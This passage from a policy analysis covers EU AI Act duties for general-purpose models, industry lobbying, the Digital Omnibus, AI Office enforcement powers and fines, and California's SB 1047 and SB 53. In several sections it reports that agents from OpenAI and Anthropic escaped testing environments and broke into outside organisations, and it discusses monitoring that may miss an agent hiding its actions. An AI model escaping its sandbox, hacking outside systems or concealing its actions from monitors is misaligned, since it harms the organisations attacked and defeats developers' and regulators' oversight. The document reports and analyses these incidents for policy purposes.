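At the end of November, the Commission proposed a compromise that dropped the term "foundation models" and required makers of particularly powerful general-purpose models to document them and accept official monitoring. After 36 hours of talks in December, Parliament and the member states agreed on two levels of duty, although the three governments had opposed a "two-tier approach" in their paper. The light duties for every general-purpose model became Article 53, and the heavier duties for the most capable models became Article 55.

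The dividing line between them is the Act's threshold of 10²⁵ training operations. According to Georgetown University's CSET, a model counts as general-purpose at a hundredth of that, 10²³. A standard rule of thumb for language models shows roughly what this means:

operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

Parameters are the model's weights, and tokens are the short pieces of text it learns from. Training a model with 100 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens takes about 6 × 10²⁴ operations, which is below the threshold. Doubling both figures gives about 2.4 × 10²⁵, which is well above it.

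Training computation is a rough measure of danger, but a developer can calculate it before training is finished and an official can check the arithmetic. It is also useful for regulating skeptics because it does not depend on what the chief executive thinks about loss of control, so a developer cannot escape the heavier duties by describing its model as harmless. However, more efficient training can keep a strong model below the threshold, as it might with Meta's Muse Spark.

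In early 2024, GPT-4 was the only system above the threshold, according to Corporate Europe Observatory. The heavier duties would therefore have fallen on OpenAI but on neither of the European firms that had lobbied against them. Mensch told Le Monde that the final Act was "perfectly manageable for us". Andrulis called it "fine" and praised the improvements "on the finish line". By July 2025 the threshold covered every frontier model, according to AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* (2025).

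Critics of the deal objected that it required too little of other developers. The constitutional law blog Verfassungsblog (2023) published an argument that the Act should have required red-teaming and layered safeguards for all foundation models, because a weakness in a model passes to every product built on it. Corporate Europe Observatory complained that negotiators had deleted most of the binding obligations Parliament had proposed, such as checks on fundamental rights.

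### The request for a two-year delay

By March 2025 Mensch sounded fairly relaxed about the law. He thought it had come too early and focused too much on technology, but Bertuzzi (2025) reported him saying that regulation was "in a workable state" and not Europe's biggest problem. Four months later he and other chief executives asked the Commission to postpone the law.

In an open letter of 3 July 2025, European business leaders called for a "two-year clock-stop" on the AI Act, according to Kroet (2025), in *Europe's top CEOs call for Commission to slow down on AI Act*. Meta's Joel Kaplan cited the letter two weeks later when he refused to sign the Code. Press counts of the signatories ranged from "more than 40" to about 50, with heise online's *Almost 50 European company bosses call for pause in AI Act implementation* counting the heads of 46 companies, forums and associations. The companies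 included Mistral, the chip-machine maker ASML, Airbus, BNP Paribas, Carrefour, Lufthansa, Mercedes-Benz, Philips and TotalEnergies, according to RCR Wireless News' *Major European enterprises urge EU to 'stop the clock' on AI Act*.

Most of these companies use AI in their business or build it into their products, so they had more to fear from the Act's rules on "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants, than from its rules on frontier models. But Silicon Canals reported that the delay they requested would have applied to both the high-risk duties and the duties on general-purpose models due in August 2025. The signatories said they supported the Act's principles but wanted the Commission to put practical standards and guidance in place before enforcing the law.

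Poland had also raised the idea of a pause at a ministers' meeting in June, and the Czech Republic wanted a delay of at least two years. Even the Commission's Henna Virkkunen had considered some form of delay. But the Commission kept to its timetable, according to IAPP's *European Commission holds firm on AI Act implementation timeline*, and the duties on general-purpose models took effect on 2 August 2025.

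### What the Digital Omnibus postponed

A year later the companies got part of what they wanted when the Digital Omnibus on AI, formally *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, came into force on 27 July 2026 and changed several of the Act's dates.

| Duty | Earlier date | Date under the Omnibus |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk uses listed in the Act, such as recruitment and credit scoring | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
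| High-risk AI in products that other EU safety laws cover | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| Machine-readable marking of AI-generated content, for systems already on the market | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2026 |
| Duties on general-purpose models, including those with systemic risk | 2 August 2025 | No change |
| The Commission's power to fine developers of those models | 2 August 2026 | No change |

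The high-risk duties were postponed by 16 months for the listed uses and by a year for regulated products. The delay will also exempt more systems, because a high-risk system that reaches the market before the new date doesn't have to comply until its maker significantly changes the design. Systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030 even if their design doesn't change.

The official reason for the delay was that technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The signatories of the 2025 letter had made much the same argument, but so had some member states, and the standards were in fact late. The delay can therefore be attributed only partly to the letter.

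The Omnibus changed almost nothing for general-purpose models. By July 2026 developers had been under the duties on these models for nearly a year, so postponing them would have meant suspending law already in force. Legislators could still have postponed the Commission's power to impose fines, which was due to begin six days after the Omnibus took effect, but they didn't. They did drop a procedure through which the Commission could have formally approved a code of practice for the whole EU, noting that such codes "have limited legal effect".

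The Omnibus is stricter in one respect. It makes the AI Office the main supervisor of products that a developer builds on its own general-purpose model, such as a chatbot, and lets officials inspect the developer's premises. National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) warned companies not to mistake the new law for a broad pause.

### Should the law regulate models or uses?

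Mensch's comparison with the C language works for many kinds of harm. A hospital that uses a chatbot to advise patients knows far more than Mistral about what could go wrong. Most of the AI Act's high-risk rules accordingly apply to particular uses.

But unlike the maker of a programming language, the maker of a language model decides in training which requests it will refuse, and that affects safety. In May 2025 Enkrypt AI, an American AI security company, reported that two Mistral models it tested were 60 times more prone than comparable models to generate child sexual exploitation material, according to Euronews' *Mistral AI models '60 times more prone' to generate child sexual exploitation* (2025). Enkrypt's business benefits from alarming results. Still, it was comparing models, not the people who use them, and a gap that large suggests that the builder's choices matter a great deal.

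The analogy fits loss of control even less well. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face while OpenAI was testing them, before any customer had used them. A law that covered only applications would hardly have applied. Mensch's 2026 warning about agents with many tools is also hard to reconcile with his 2023 claim that nothing in the models' behaviour justified new rules.

Another problem with regulating only applications is that small businesses that build on large models would bear the cost of compliance while the few companies that make the models regulated themselves, as Centre for Future Generations' *Europe's imperative to shape a safe AI future* pointed out. The Future of Life Institute's *Protect the EU AI Act* (2023) added that companies such as OpenAI already sell access to their models, so the model is itself a product.

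### Costs, sovereignty and evidence

Defenders of smaller firms often cited compliance costs. DIGITALEUROPE (2023), a trade association, used Commission data to estimate that a company with 50 employees could spend well over €300,000 to bring one AI-enabled product to market under the Act. It later supported limiting the duties on foundation models to transparency. But the estimate is for a product that uses AI, and exempting foundation models would not remove that cost. The exemption might raise the cost if the small firm had to test a model whose developer had told it very little.

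The cost argument is stronger for a small developer near the compute threshold, because the cost of safety testing does not fall in proportion to a company's revenue. In the worked example, €50 million of real safety work would be a minor expense for Google and a serious one for a start-up. The threshold exempts most start-ups for now, but Mensch wants to catch up with the American leaders, and a company that does so will probably cross the threshold long before its revenue matches theirs.

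France and Germany also argued that strict rules would hurt home-grown companies and leave Europe dependent on foreign suppliers. But the Act also binds American companies that sell models in Europe, and in early 2024 its heavier duties would have affected only OpenAI. Exempting all foundation models would have helped OpenAI at least as much as Mistral.

Mistral's dealings weakened the argument further. In February 2024 it announced that Microsoft would invest €15 million in the company and distribute its models on Microsoft's servers. *Mistral AI, Microsoft talks overlapped with lobbying EU AI Act* (Bertuzzi, 2024) reports that the talks took place while Mistral was lobbying, since Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, said they had taken "some months of work". Green MEPs asked the Commission to examine whether Mistral had acted as a front for Microsoft. The overlap does not establish that,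 and a start-up short of computing power had an obvious reason to make such a deal. But the deal does show that lighter rules did not guarantee independence. Aleph Alpha has since agreed to merge into Canada's Cohere.

The lobbyists said little about whether AI could cause a catastrophe. The three governments' paper doesn't mention loss of control or any other catastrophic risk. Its closest argument is that the EU should not impose "un-tested norms" on foundation models. That was a fair worry in 2023, when regulators had little experience with such models, but it is hard to apply to red-teaming, which leading companies have already adopted. The same paper describes red-teaming as something the industry already does, and the Verfassungsblog article made the same observation to argue that the law should require it.

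Little in the public record suggests that disbelief in catastrophe drove the lobbying. The companies made commercial and legal arguments and expressed some doubt that the proposed duties were the right remedy. Mensch does play down apocalyptic risks, but an executive at a small European company who worried about those risks might have made almost all the same arguments.

### Mistral before and after it signed

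Mistral signed the Code within a month of asking for the delay. Aleph Alpha signed too, according to the entry *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* on Kris Yotam's wiki. A company can want a law postponed and still choose the easiest way to comply once the date is fixed. If Mistral had no systemic-risk model yet, signing required very little of it at first.

In May 2024, before the Code existed, Mistral and 15 other companies signed the UK and South Korean governments' *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), promising to publish safety frameworks. Ten of the 16 had done so by December 2025, five months after the Code appeared, judging by the list in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a survey by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. Mistral, IBM and Samsung were among the six that had not. Cohere had published a framework even though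 its chief executive also doubts talk of extinction, so skepticism alone does not explain why Mistral had not.

Mistral may have given the AI Office an unpublished framework, since the Code does not always require even a public summary. The public therefore cannot tell from Mistral's silence whether it had a careful framework, had a poor one, or did not yet need one.

Mistral's position on openness about training data seems to have changed little. In early 2024 Mensch said that the Act should not force him to disclose business secrets. After Mistral signed the Code, Stanford CRFM's *Mistral Transparency Report*, which grades the company on openness, found that the company gave no information about its training data and said plainly that it would not. The Act's duty to publish a summary of training content does not apply to older models until August 2027, so this refusal is not necessarily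 a breach.

Mistral's view of who is responsible for safety seems not to have changed much, based on the documents for a newer model, Mistral Medium 3.5. Mistral released the model's weights for anyone to download. In the model card, it classes the model as general-purpose AI under the Act and assigns responsibility for safety to the companies that deploy it, according to a summary by the third-party tracker ConductAtlas, *Mistral Medium 3.5 Model Card*. The summary is weaker evidence than a full safety report would be, but the position it describes is very close to the one Mensch took in 2023, when he said that application developers should be responsible for making AI safe.

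Mistral's published documents show no clear improvement in its safety work since it signed. This does not prove that its compliance is only formal, because the most informative documents would be confidential. A regulator with access to them could determine whether it is, but customers and outside researchers cannot.

### What the lobbying achieved

The 2023 campaign probably had its largest effect on models below the threshold. Parliament had wanted substantial duties for foundation models in general, but most developers ended up with little more than documentation, copyright and transparency duties. Their safety testing still depends mostly on their own convictions and customer demand. The campaign failed to replace binding law with codes of conduct or to keep the most capable models out of the Act.

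The 2025 campaign did not delay the duties on general-purpose models. Mistral, which had once said lawmakers could not sensibly regulate models at all, has since asked for more modest changes. In its April 2026 policy paper, *European AI*, the company called for clearer documentation requirements, defined thresholds for systemic risk, and a rule that standards and guidance must exist before new duties apply. It did not ask the EU to abolish the duties on general-purpose models.

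## EU enforcement against model developers since August 2026

The Commission's power to enforce the duties on general-purpose models began on schedule on 2 August 2026, despite lobbying for a delay. Until then, the AI Office could ask developers for information but could not compel an answer. It can now demand documents, test models itself, order changes or a recall, and impose fines. In the first four months it sent out many questions. Press coverage of those months reports no fines against model developers.

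### What the AI Office can do, step by step

The AI Office may begin with a "structured dialogue", or talks with the developer before formal action. The first formal step is a demand under Article 91 of the AI Act for the documents that the developer must write under Articles 53 and 55, plus any further information officials need to judge whether the firm complies. The demand must set a deadline and state the fines for incomplete or misleading answers. Lawyers may reply on the firm's behalf, but the firm remains responsible for what they write.

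The Office can test a model itself if the documents are not enough, or to investigate a systemic risk, for example after an alert from the Commission's scientific panel of independent experts. Article 92 of the AI Act requires the Office to first consult the AI Board, which is made up of representatives of national governments.

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) lets testers request access to a model's weights, its source code and the machines that host it, up to everything the developer's own employees can use. The Commission can also make the developer switch off logs that would record what the testers do, which makes it harder for the developer to learn the tests and train its next model to pass them. When the Commission appoints outside testers, it must check whether they have had contracts with the developer in the past 12 months.

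As a next step, the European Commission can use Article 93 of the AI Act to order a developer to comply with Articles 53 and 54, which cover documentation, copyright and the appointment of a representative in Europe. Article 93 does not mention Article 55, which contains the safety duties. The Commission can order better safeguards against a systemic risk only after testing the model and finding "serious and substantiated concern". It can also restrict a model's sale, or withdraw or recall the model, where this is "necessary and appropriate".

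Before imposing a fine, the Commission must send the developer its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a reply. If it sees an urgent risk of serious damage and an initial look at the evidence points to a breach, it can keep a model off the market before opening a case.

### How large a fine could be

Article 101 of the EU AI Act lets the European Commission fine a model developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover in the previous financial year or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with less than €500 million in turnover could therefore, in theory, be fined much more than 3%. Meta's revenue in 2025 was about $201 billion, so its maximum fine is about $6 billion.

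| Annual worldwide revenue | Maximum fine | Share of revenue |
|---|---|---|
| €100 million | €15 million | 15% |
| €500 million | €15 million | 3% |
| €10 billion | €300 million | 3% |
| $201 billion (Meta, 2025) | $6 billion | 3% |

Article 101 allows the Commission to fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, for breaching its duties, ignoring an order, refusing access to a model or giving misleading information. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) gives a maximum of 1% for failures to supply information or access, but Article 101 applies the same 3% to them.

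The developer must have acted "intentionally or negligently", and a firm that skips the required work can be negligent even if its leaders sincerely believe there is no danger.

The fine would probably be far below the maximum. The Commission must consider how serious the breach was and how long it lasted, keep the fine proportionate, and take into account any commitments the firm made under the Code of Practice. The EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

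In the worked example, the invented firm faced a €1 billion fine and did real safety work only if the chance of paper compliance being caught exceeded 4.8%. Meta's maximum fine is a little over €5 billion. With a fine of that size, real work becomes cheaper than paper compliance once the chance of being caught passes about 1%.

A start-up with revenue below €500 million would spend €2 million on paper compliance and risk a fine of at most €15 million, while the real work would cost €50 million. Paper compliance would therefore be cheaper even if the firm were certain to be caught, although a small developer might find cheaper ways to do the real work. Such a firm has more to fear from a recall. Mistral would lose its home market, whereas Meta withheld a version of Llama from Europe in 2024 and showed that it can do without that market for a while.

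The long limitation period also makes paper compliance riskier. The Commission can fine a developer up to five years after a breach, and each formal request for information restarts the five years, up to a limit of ten. A 1% chance of detection each year adds up to 4.9% over five years, just above the 4.8% that the invented firm needed. The Commission could still fine a developer after an accident in 2030 for a poor risk assessment that nobody read closely in 2026.

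### The requests of August 2026

The AI Office sent its first formal demands for information on 24 August, three weeks after it gained the power to do so, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mätzler's firm, which represents AI developers in Europe, had found the Office "very cooperative" until then. The documents were titled "Simple request for information", which Mätzler thought an understatement. The Office asked developers of models with systemic risk extra questions about their duties under Article 55.

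The Commission's Henna Virkkunen said in Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* that the safety questions went to some of the developers with the "most advanced" models. Not every developer received them, because the Commission had already been in close talks with a few.

The questions about security covered both computer systems and buildings. Virkkunen asked how developers prevent people, or an AI, from stealing a model. The Commission also asked how much access developers give outside evaluators, what they do with outside safety recommendations, and how they monitor the use of a model after release.

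These are sensible questions to put to a skeptic, because a firm can answer most of them with facts that officials can check, such as whether it gave an outside evaluator access to the model. Asking how likely the firm thinks loss of control is would have invited an opinion. But officials will not learn from the firm's answers whether the evaluators found the right problems, or whether the monitoring software would notice an agent trying to hide what it was doing.

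The Commission separately asked more than 30 companies how they comply with European copyright rules. Borak (2026) reported in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* that the recipients of the August requests were in the United States, Europe and Asia.

### Thin summaries of training data

The companies that Virkkunen's officials contacted about copyright included developers that had not published a summary of their training data. Article 53 requires this summary, and the Commission supplies a form for it. Euractiv found that many developers had given only sketchy information or none. It did not publish a count, so it is hard to say how common the problem is.

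Failing to publish a summary of training data is non-compliance, unless the model is old enough that the developer has until August 2027 to publish one. A summary with little detail is a good example of formal compliance. The developer has filled in the form, and a quick check would find the required document, but a novelist or a newspaper could not tell from it whether the developer had used their work.

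Developers regard their training data as a trade secret, and a detailed summary could help a rights-holder sue them. These concerns don't depend on whether they believe in AI catastrophe. In the terms of the worked example, *v*, the value of the real work to the firm, is negative, because honest disclosure could lose the firm money even if preparing it cost nothing. For safety work, *v* is usually small but positive, since even a firm that doubts loss of control gets some benefit from a secure sandbox. Developers may therefore do somewhat better on safety than on training data.

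If developers submit sketchy training-data summaries, officials have a reason to expect their safety documents to be worse. Anyone, including journalists and rights-holders, can read a summary and complain that it is vague. Most of the safety documents go to the AI Office in confidence, so far fewer people can criticize a thin one.

### Questions about agents that escaped

Officials said OpenAI and Anthropic had told the Commission about their agents' break-ins at outside organisations before the news became public (Foo, 2026). The Commission's tone hardened over the following weeks. On 11 September, its spokesman Thomas Regnier said it was high time for the developers to "get their house in order" and that in extreme cases the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*).

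In October the Commission demanded information from both companies about the attacks, according to dpa-AFX's *KI-Angriffe* (2026). Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026) reports that each had already handed over documents voluntarily, but that the AI Office found them insufficient. On 9 October the scientific panel held a special meeting on loss-of-control incidents, how far people can monitor advanced models, and recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build better AI, according to the European Commission's *AI scientific panel*. Virkkunen told the panel that the Commission was asking, among other things, whether developers run their models in environments the models cannot escape.

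By late November the Commission had asked the two companies for more information. According to a report relayed in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), it asked how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and how each company had since changed its risk assessment, security and safety practices. It also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor.

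The question about changed practices is the most useful of these for telling real safety work from paperwork. Officials can ask to see what a developer changed after an accident, such as a new sandbox, a new alarm or a cancelled test, and a developer that only rewrote its safety framework will have less to show them.

The AI Act may not cover the incidents. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raised the question of whether the law applies to models that escape while their developer is testing them. Constantin cites lawyers who argue that it does not, because the Act exempts research. If they are right, the Commission can demand a secure sandbox only for a model already on the market, and a developer could test a more dangerous model in a less secure sandbox for months before release.

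The Commission has some answers to this. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reports that one of the two OpenAI models involved was Sol, the company's flagship. If Europeans could already use Sol, Article 55 required OpenAI to protect it and assess its risks, whatever else OpenAI's staff were doing with it. The attack also damaged a real company, so the exemption's usual justification, that research inside a laboratory puts nobody outside at risk, hardly applies. But these arguments would not help with a model that OpenAI had never released. A court may have to settle the matter, and the Commission would be wise to ask legislators to close the gap before then.

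Regulating sandboxes also requires little agreement about the risk of catastrophe. A developer who agrees with LeCun that bad sandboxes caused the Hugging Face break-in should have no objection in principle to proving that its own sandbox is secure.

### What is public about Meta

Meta, the most prominent developer outside the Code of Practice, had good reason to expect early questions. Borak also lists Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic among the companies whose models were involved in recent hacking incidents.

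The Commission did not name the companies it questioned in August. Euractiv asked Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and Mistral whether they were among them, and none replied immediately. More than 30 companies received questions, but published counts put the Code's signatories at only about 26, so some of the companies questioned must not have signed it. Meta is probably one of these, though this is inferred from the counts rather than reported.

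Coverage of the Commission's questions from August to November names only OpenAI and Anthropic as subjects of an investigation. Both companies signed the Code in full, and their leaders warn of catastrophe. The coverage does not report an investigation or a fine against Meta or any other non-signatory, though the Commission could be keeping an investigation confidential.

The Commission's choice of targets can be explained without assuming any favour to Meta, because it followed the best-known accidents. As a result, the first months of enforcement provide almost no evidence about how a developer who doubts the risk responds to pressure. They provide some unflattering evidence about developers who take the danger seriously, since officials found that the documents OpenAI and Anthropic volunteered were inadequate.

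The Digital Omnibus put the Commission in charge of AI features inside very large online platforms, including Facebook and Instagram. The Commission can impose repeated penalty payments for these features, according to *EU draft lets AI Office restart 5-year fining clock* (Rijo, 2026). So even if Meta's latest model fell below the computing threshold for systemic risk, the Commission would still oversee the assistant that Meta builds on it. On 12 October the Commission published draft procedures for such cases and planned to adopt them by the end of the year.

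### The Office's staff

Just before enforcement began, a Commission official said the AI Office had 145 employees in six teams, with 34 working on regulation and compliance and 38 on AI safety (Soares, 2026, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*). Other counts differ slightly. Stan gave a figure of 36 for the unit that evaluates models, and Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office* gave 40 for the safety staff.

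Those 36 to 40 people have to read every safety framework and model report, follow up on serious incidents, and test models built by some of the richest companies in the world. The compliance team handles copyright and documentation for dozens of developers, and now also covers the AI features of the large platforms.

The Office is gaining capacity, but slowly. Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing* reported that the Commission expects to add about 40 posts to the two teams in 2027, which would enlarge them by more than half. The Oxford professor Alessandro Abate has joined as chief scientific adviser, and the 60 experts on the scientific panel can carry out evaluations. The Office has also opened a channel for whistleblowers, who may be the easiest source of evidence that a firm's documents do not match its work. Christoph reports that the Swiss think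 tank Pour Demain has recommended a larger increase, to at least 160 staff supervising general-purpose models by 2030.

A small office can still deter paper compliance if it chooses its cases well. If a close examination of a model and its documents exposes superficial work half the time, the Office would need to examine about one developer in ten to reach the 4.8% chance of detection in the worked example. Perhaps a dozen companies build models near the frontier, so one or two thorough examinations a year might be enough. If examinations exposed superficial work only one time in ten, the Office would have to examine almost half of the developers.

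Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, a non-profit that works on AI risk, reached a similar conclusion without doing a calculation. She told Soares that the Office should concentrate on the few companies with the most capable models, and that it should not neglect biological risks and loss of control just because nobody had yet seen a "warning shot". The incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic have made her second recommendation easier to follow.

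The quality of the examiners matters as much as their number. Christoph points out that few independent evaluators are qualified to assess frontier models. Many of the qualified ones will have recently worked for the developers, and the Commission has to weigh such ties when judging their independence. This rule is right, but it further reduces the number of evaluators available.

### Cooperation or penalties

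The Commission prefers talking with developers to punishing them. An official told Soares that the Office wanted a "constructive dialogue", and there is a respectable case for this approach. Regulators learn most about an accident from the company that had it, and a company that expects a fine for every report may disclose as little as the law allows. Researchers also still disagree about which safety measures work, so a developer and a regulator may find a better remedy in a few weeks of talks than a court would in several years. Under Article 93, the Commission can also make a developer's commitments binding and then close the case, much as it does in competition law.

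Christoph finds some support for patience in the Commission's handling of the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. The Commission opened proceedings against X within months of the law's first duties taking effect in 2023, and later against TikTok, Meta and others. None of these early cases led to a fine in the first year. Christoph says the platforms still began to take the law more seriously, but offers no measurement of that change. The platforms were also responding to formal proceedings with published findings, which put much more pressure on a company than a confidential questionnaire does.

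Cooperation also depends on the company. Before August, OpenAI gave the Commission access to a new model, while Anthropic was slower to do so with its Mythos model, according to IAPP's *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model*. Regnier responded that the Commission would obtain access, if needed, once its powers began. A developer that doubts the risk has even less reason to volunteer access, because it expects to learn nothing useful.

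In November 2026 three non-profits, The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain, called for firm enforcement in an open letter to EU leaders. Two members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell joined them. According to Uuk's summary, the signatories urge the Commission to follow its questions by using the rest of its powers, including evaluations, fines and removal from the market. Their most important argument is that the heaviest duties depend on what developers declare about themselves, so they want the EU to be able to verify those claims, including how much computing power a developer used and its test results. They also think full enforcement would benefit European companies, whereas Mistral's lobbyists used to say the opposite.

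An earlier letter, which SaferAI helped organise in July, argued that the credibility of the whole system depends on "penalties being used in appropriate circumstances". Touzet expected the first three to six months to shape enforcement for years. By that standard the Commission has been slow, but four months is a short time to build a case that will survive in court. Losing such a case would encourage developers who hoped the law was weak.

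Penalties also have political consequences for the EU. When the Commission announced an €890 million fine against Google under a different law, President Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and threatened retaliation. Developers know this, and some will take the threat of a large fine less seriously. A fine that nobody expects the Commission to impose does not change the invented firm's calculations, however large the legal maximum.

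The case for using the stronger powers is better than the case for waiting, but the order in which the Commission uses them matters. Fining developers for missing training-data summaries would be the easiest place to start, because the breach is plain, but firms would mainly learn to file their documents, which most already have reason to do. An evaluation under Article 92 would do more to change the behaviour of a firm that sees no point in safety work, since that firm's best hope is that nobody will compare its documents with its model. The Commission could begin with one developer, publish what it can of the results, and fine only a firm that refuses to fix the problems testers find.

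## California's frontier AI laws, from SB 1047 to SB 53

Meta, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic are all headquartered in California, so the state can regulate them. State Senator Scott Wiener wrote two bills to reduce the risk of their most capable models, known as frontier models, causing a catastrophe. SB 1047 would have required developers to take reasonable care to prevent severe harm, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. A year later he signed SB 53, which mainly requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. It took effect on 1 January 2026.

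### The two bills compared

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) covered models that took more than 10²⁶ operations and over $100 million to train. Before training one, a developer would have had to be able to carry out a "full shutdown", stopping the training and every copy of the model under its control. The developer would also have had to write a safety protocol precise enough for an outsider to "readily ascertain" whether the developer had followed it.

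Before releasing the model, the developer would have had to assess whether it could cause "critical harm", such as mass casualties from a biological weapon or $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. The bill would have banned release if the risk was unreasonable. From 2026, an independent auditor would have checked the developer's compliance every year, and a senior executive would have signed an annual statement about the remaining risks.

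The Attorney General could have sued a developer for neglecting its duties under these rules, but not for harm alone. To decide whether a developer had taken reasonable care, a court could have compared its protocol with those of developers with similarly powerful models. A developer that dismissed the risk of losing control of AI might therefore have had to explain in court why it did much less to prevent it than its competitors.

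The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) has no general duty of care. It uses the same computing threshold but reserves most duties for developers with annual revenue above $500 million. These developers must have a framework that describes how they approach ten topics, including identifying dangerous capabilities, protecting model weights and managing the risk that a model used inside the company will circumvent oversight. They must publish summaries of their risk assessments when they release a model, and regularly send the Governor's Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of any catastrophic risks from using their models internally.

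SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage. The incident must involve the model helping with a weapon of mass destruction, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or "evading the control" of its developer or user. California therefore put loss of control in the statute itself, whereas the EU left it to the Code of Practice.

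| Duty | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53 (in force) |
|---|---|---|
| Safety plan | Requirements that an outsider can check | Ten topics, with the content left to the firm |
| Shutdown | Ability to stop training and all copies the firm controls | None |
| Release | Ban if the risk of critical harm is unreasonable | Publication of risk summaries |
| Outside audit | Every year from 2026 | None |
| Incident reports | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
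| Protected whistleblowers | Employees, contractors and unpaid advisers | Employees who work on critical safety risks |
| Maximum penalty | 10% of the model's computing cost, then 30%, plus damages | $1 million per violation |

### Who fought SB 1047

Yann LeCun, then at Meta, attacked SB 1047, arguing that it rested on an illusion of existential risk and that regulating research would greatly damage the field. Meta itself raised more practical objections. It said the bill relied on standards that did not yet exist and would discourage developers from releasing open models, because they could be liable for what other people did with those models.

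Meta's objection about open models had merit, because it could not have supervised thousands of copies retrained by others. Under SB 1047, the original developer remained partly responsible for such a copy unless the retraining was very extensive, using at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations. But the bill required only reasonable care, and the shutdown duty did not extend to copies outside the developer's control.

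OpenAI also opposed the bill, although its leaders warn of catastrophe. It argued that the federal government should handle such risks and that the bill could drive talent out of California. Anthropic asked for amendments, got some of them, and then said the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. Elon Musk, whose company xAI would have had to comply, supported the bill. Whether a company's leaders believed in the danger therefore did not reliably predict its position.

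Some AI workers wanted more regulation than their employers did. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis, *SB 1047* (2024), opens with a statement by current and former employees of frontier companies, who warned that losing control of AI could lead to human extinction. Eight members of Congress from California opposed the bill, calling its concerns "hypothetical", according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local.

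The legislature passed SB 1047 by 48 votes to 16 in the Assembly and 30 to 9 in the Senate (*Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*). Newsom vetoed it a month later. In his veto message, he agreed that California could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting, but objected that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models, which could give the public a "false sense of security". He also objected that it ignored whether a model was used in a dangerous setting, and he wanted rules based more firmly on evidence.

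### What Wiener gave up to pass SB 53

Newsom asked a group of experts, led by Fei-Fei Li, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar and Jennifer Tour Chayes, to recommend a better approach. The resulting paper, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), favoured transparency, incident reporting and independent evaluation. The group drew a lesson from the tobacco industry, which had concealed its knowledge that smoking causes lung cancer. AI companies also know more about their products' dangers than anybody else, so the experts wanted the law to make that knowledge public.

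SB 53 follows much of this advice, but Wiener weakened it considerably to reduce opposition. In its analysis of *SB 53* (2025), the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection listed the main changes:

- The bill lost its requirement for independent audits, which would have started in 2030.
- The maximum fine fell from $10 million to $1 million.
- The revenue threshold for the fuller duties rose from $100 million to $500 million.
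- The Attorney General lost the power to update which developers the law covers.
- Contractors lost their protection as whistleblowers.
- Some kinds of incident became reportable only if they caused actual harm.

Contractors often test models for developers, so the whistleblower change removed protection from some of the people best placed to notice a problem. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) criticised the late amendments for narrowing who qualifies. Even among employees, the special protection covers only those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing critical safety risks. A company that thinks those risks are imaginary will give few people such jobs, so few of its employees will have this protection. Other employees can still rely on California's general whistleblower law, but that law mainly protects reports of illegal conduct,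 and a dangerous decision may be legal.

Despite these changes, several trade groups opposed the bill. The Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress wanted to stop it, while the California Chamber of Commerce, TechNet and the Computer & Communications Industry Association demanded further amendments. In a joint letter, these three complained that a company could face a $1 million fine for a "paperwork error" and asked for 60 days to correct violations. They also thought the law should focus on a model's risk rather than its developer's size, since a small company such as China's DeepSeek can build a powerful model. This last objection is a good one, and the governor's experts had made it too. It is also a reason for a broader law, though these groups showed little enthusiasm for one in 2024.

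OpenAI told Newsom that AI laboratories should have to meet only federal standards, according to *Scott Wiener on his fight to make Big Tech disclose AI's dangers*. Anthropic endorsed SB 53. Meta called it a step towards the balanced regulation it favoured, but asked for improvements. Two months earlier, Meta had refused to sign the EU's much more demanding Code. Its response to SB 53 fits its habit of accepting rules close to what it already does.

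The Senate gave final approval by 29 votes to 8, according to LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025). In the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California’s world-leading artificial intelligence industry* (2025), Newsom praised the law for protecting the public while supporting innovation. But SB 53 does little to address the main complaint in his veto message. It keeps SB 1047's computing threshold and adds a revenue threshold, so its main duties fall even more narrowly on the biggest companies.

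### How a promise becomes a legal duty

Many developers had already promised to test their models for severe risks. Wiener said in a California State Senate release that SB 53 "codifies these voluntary commitments", and named Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic among the companies that had made them.

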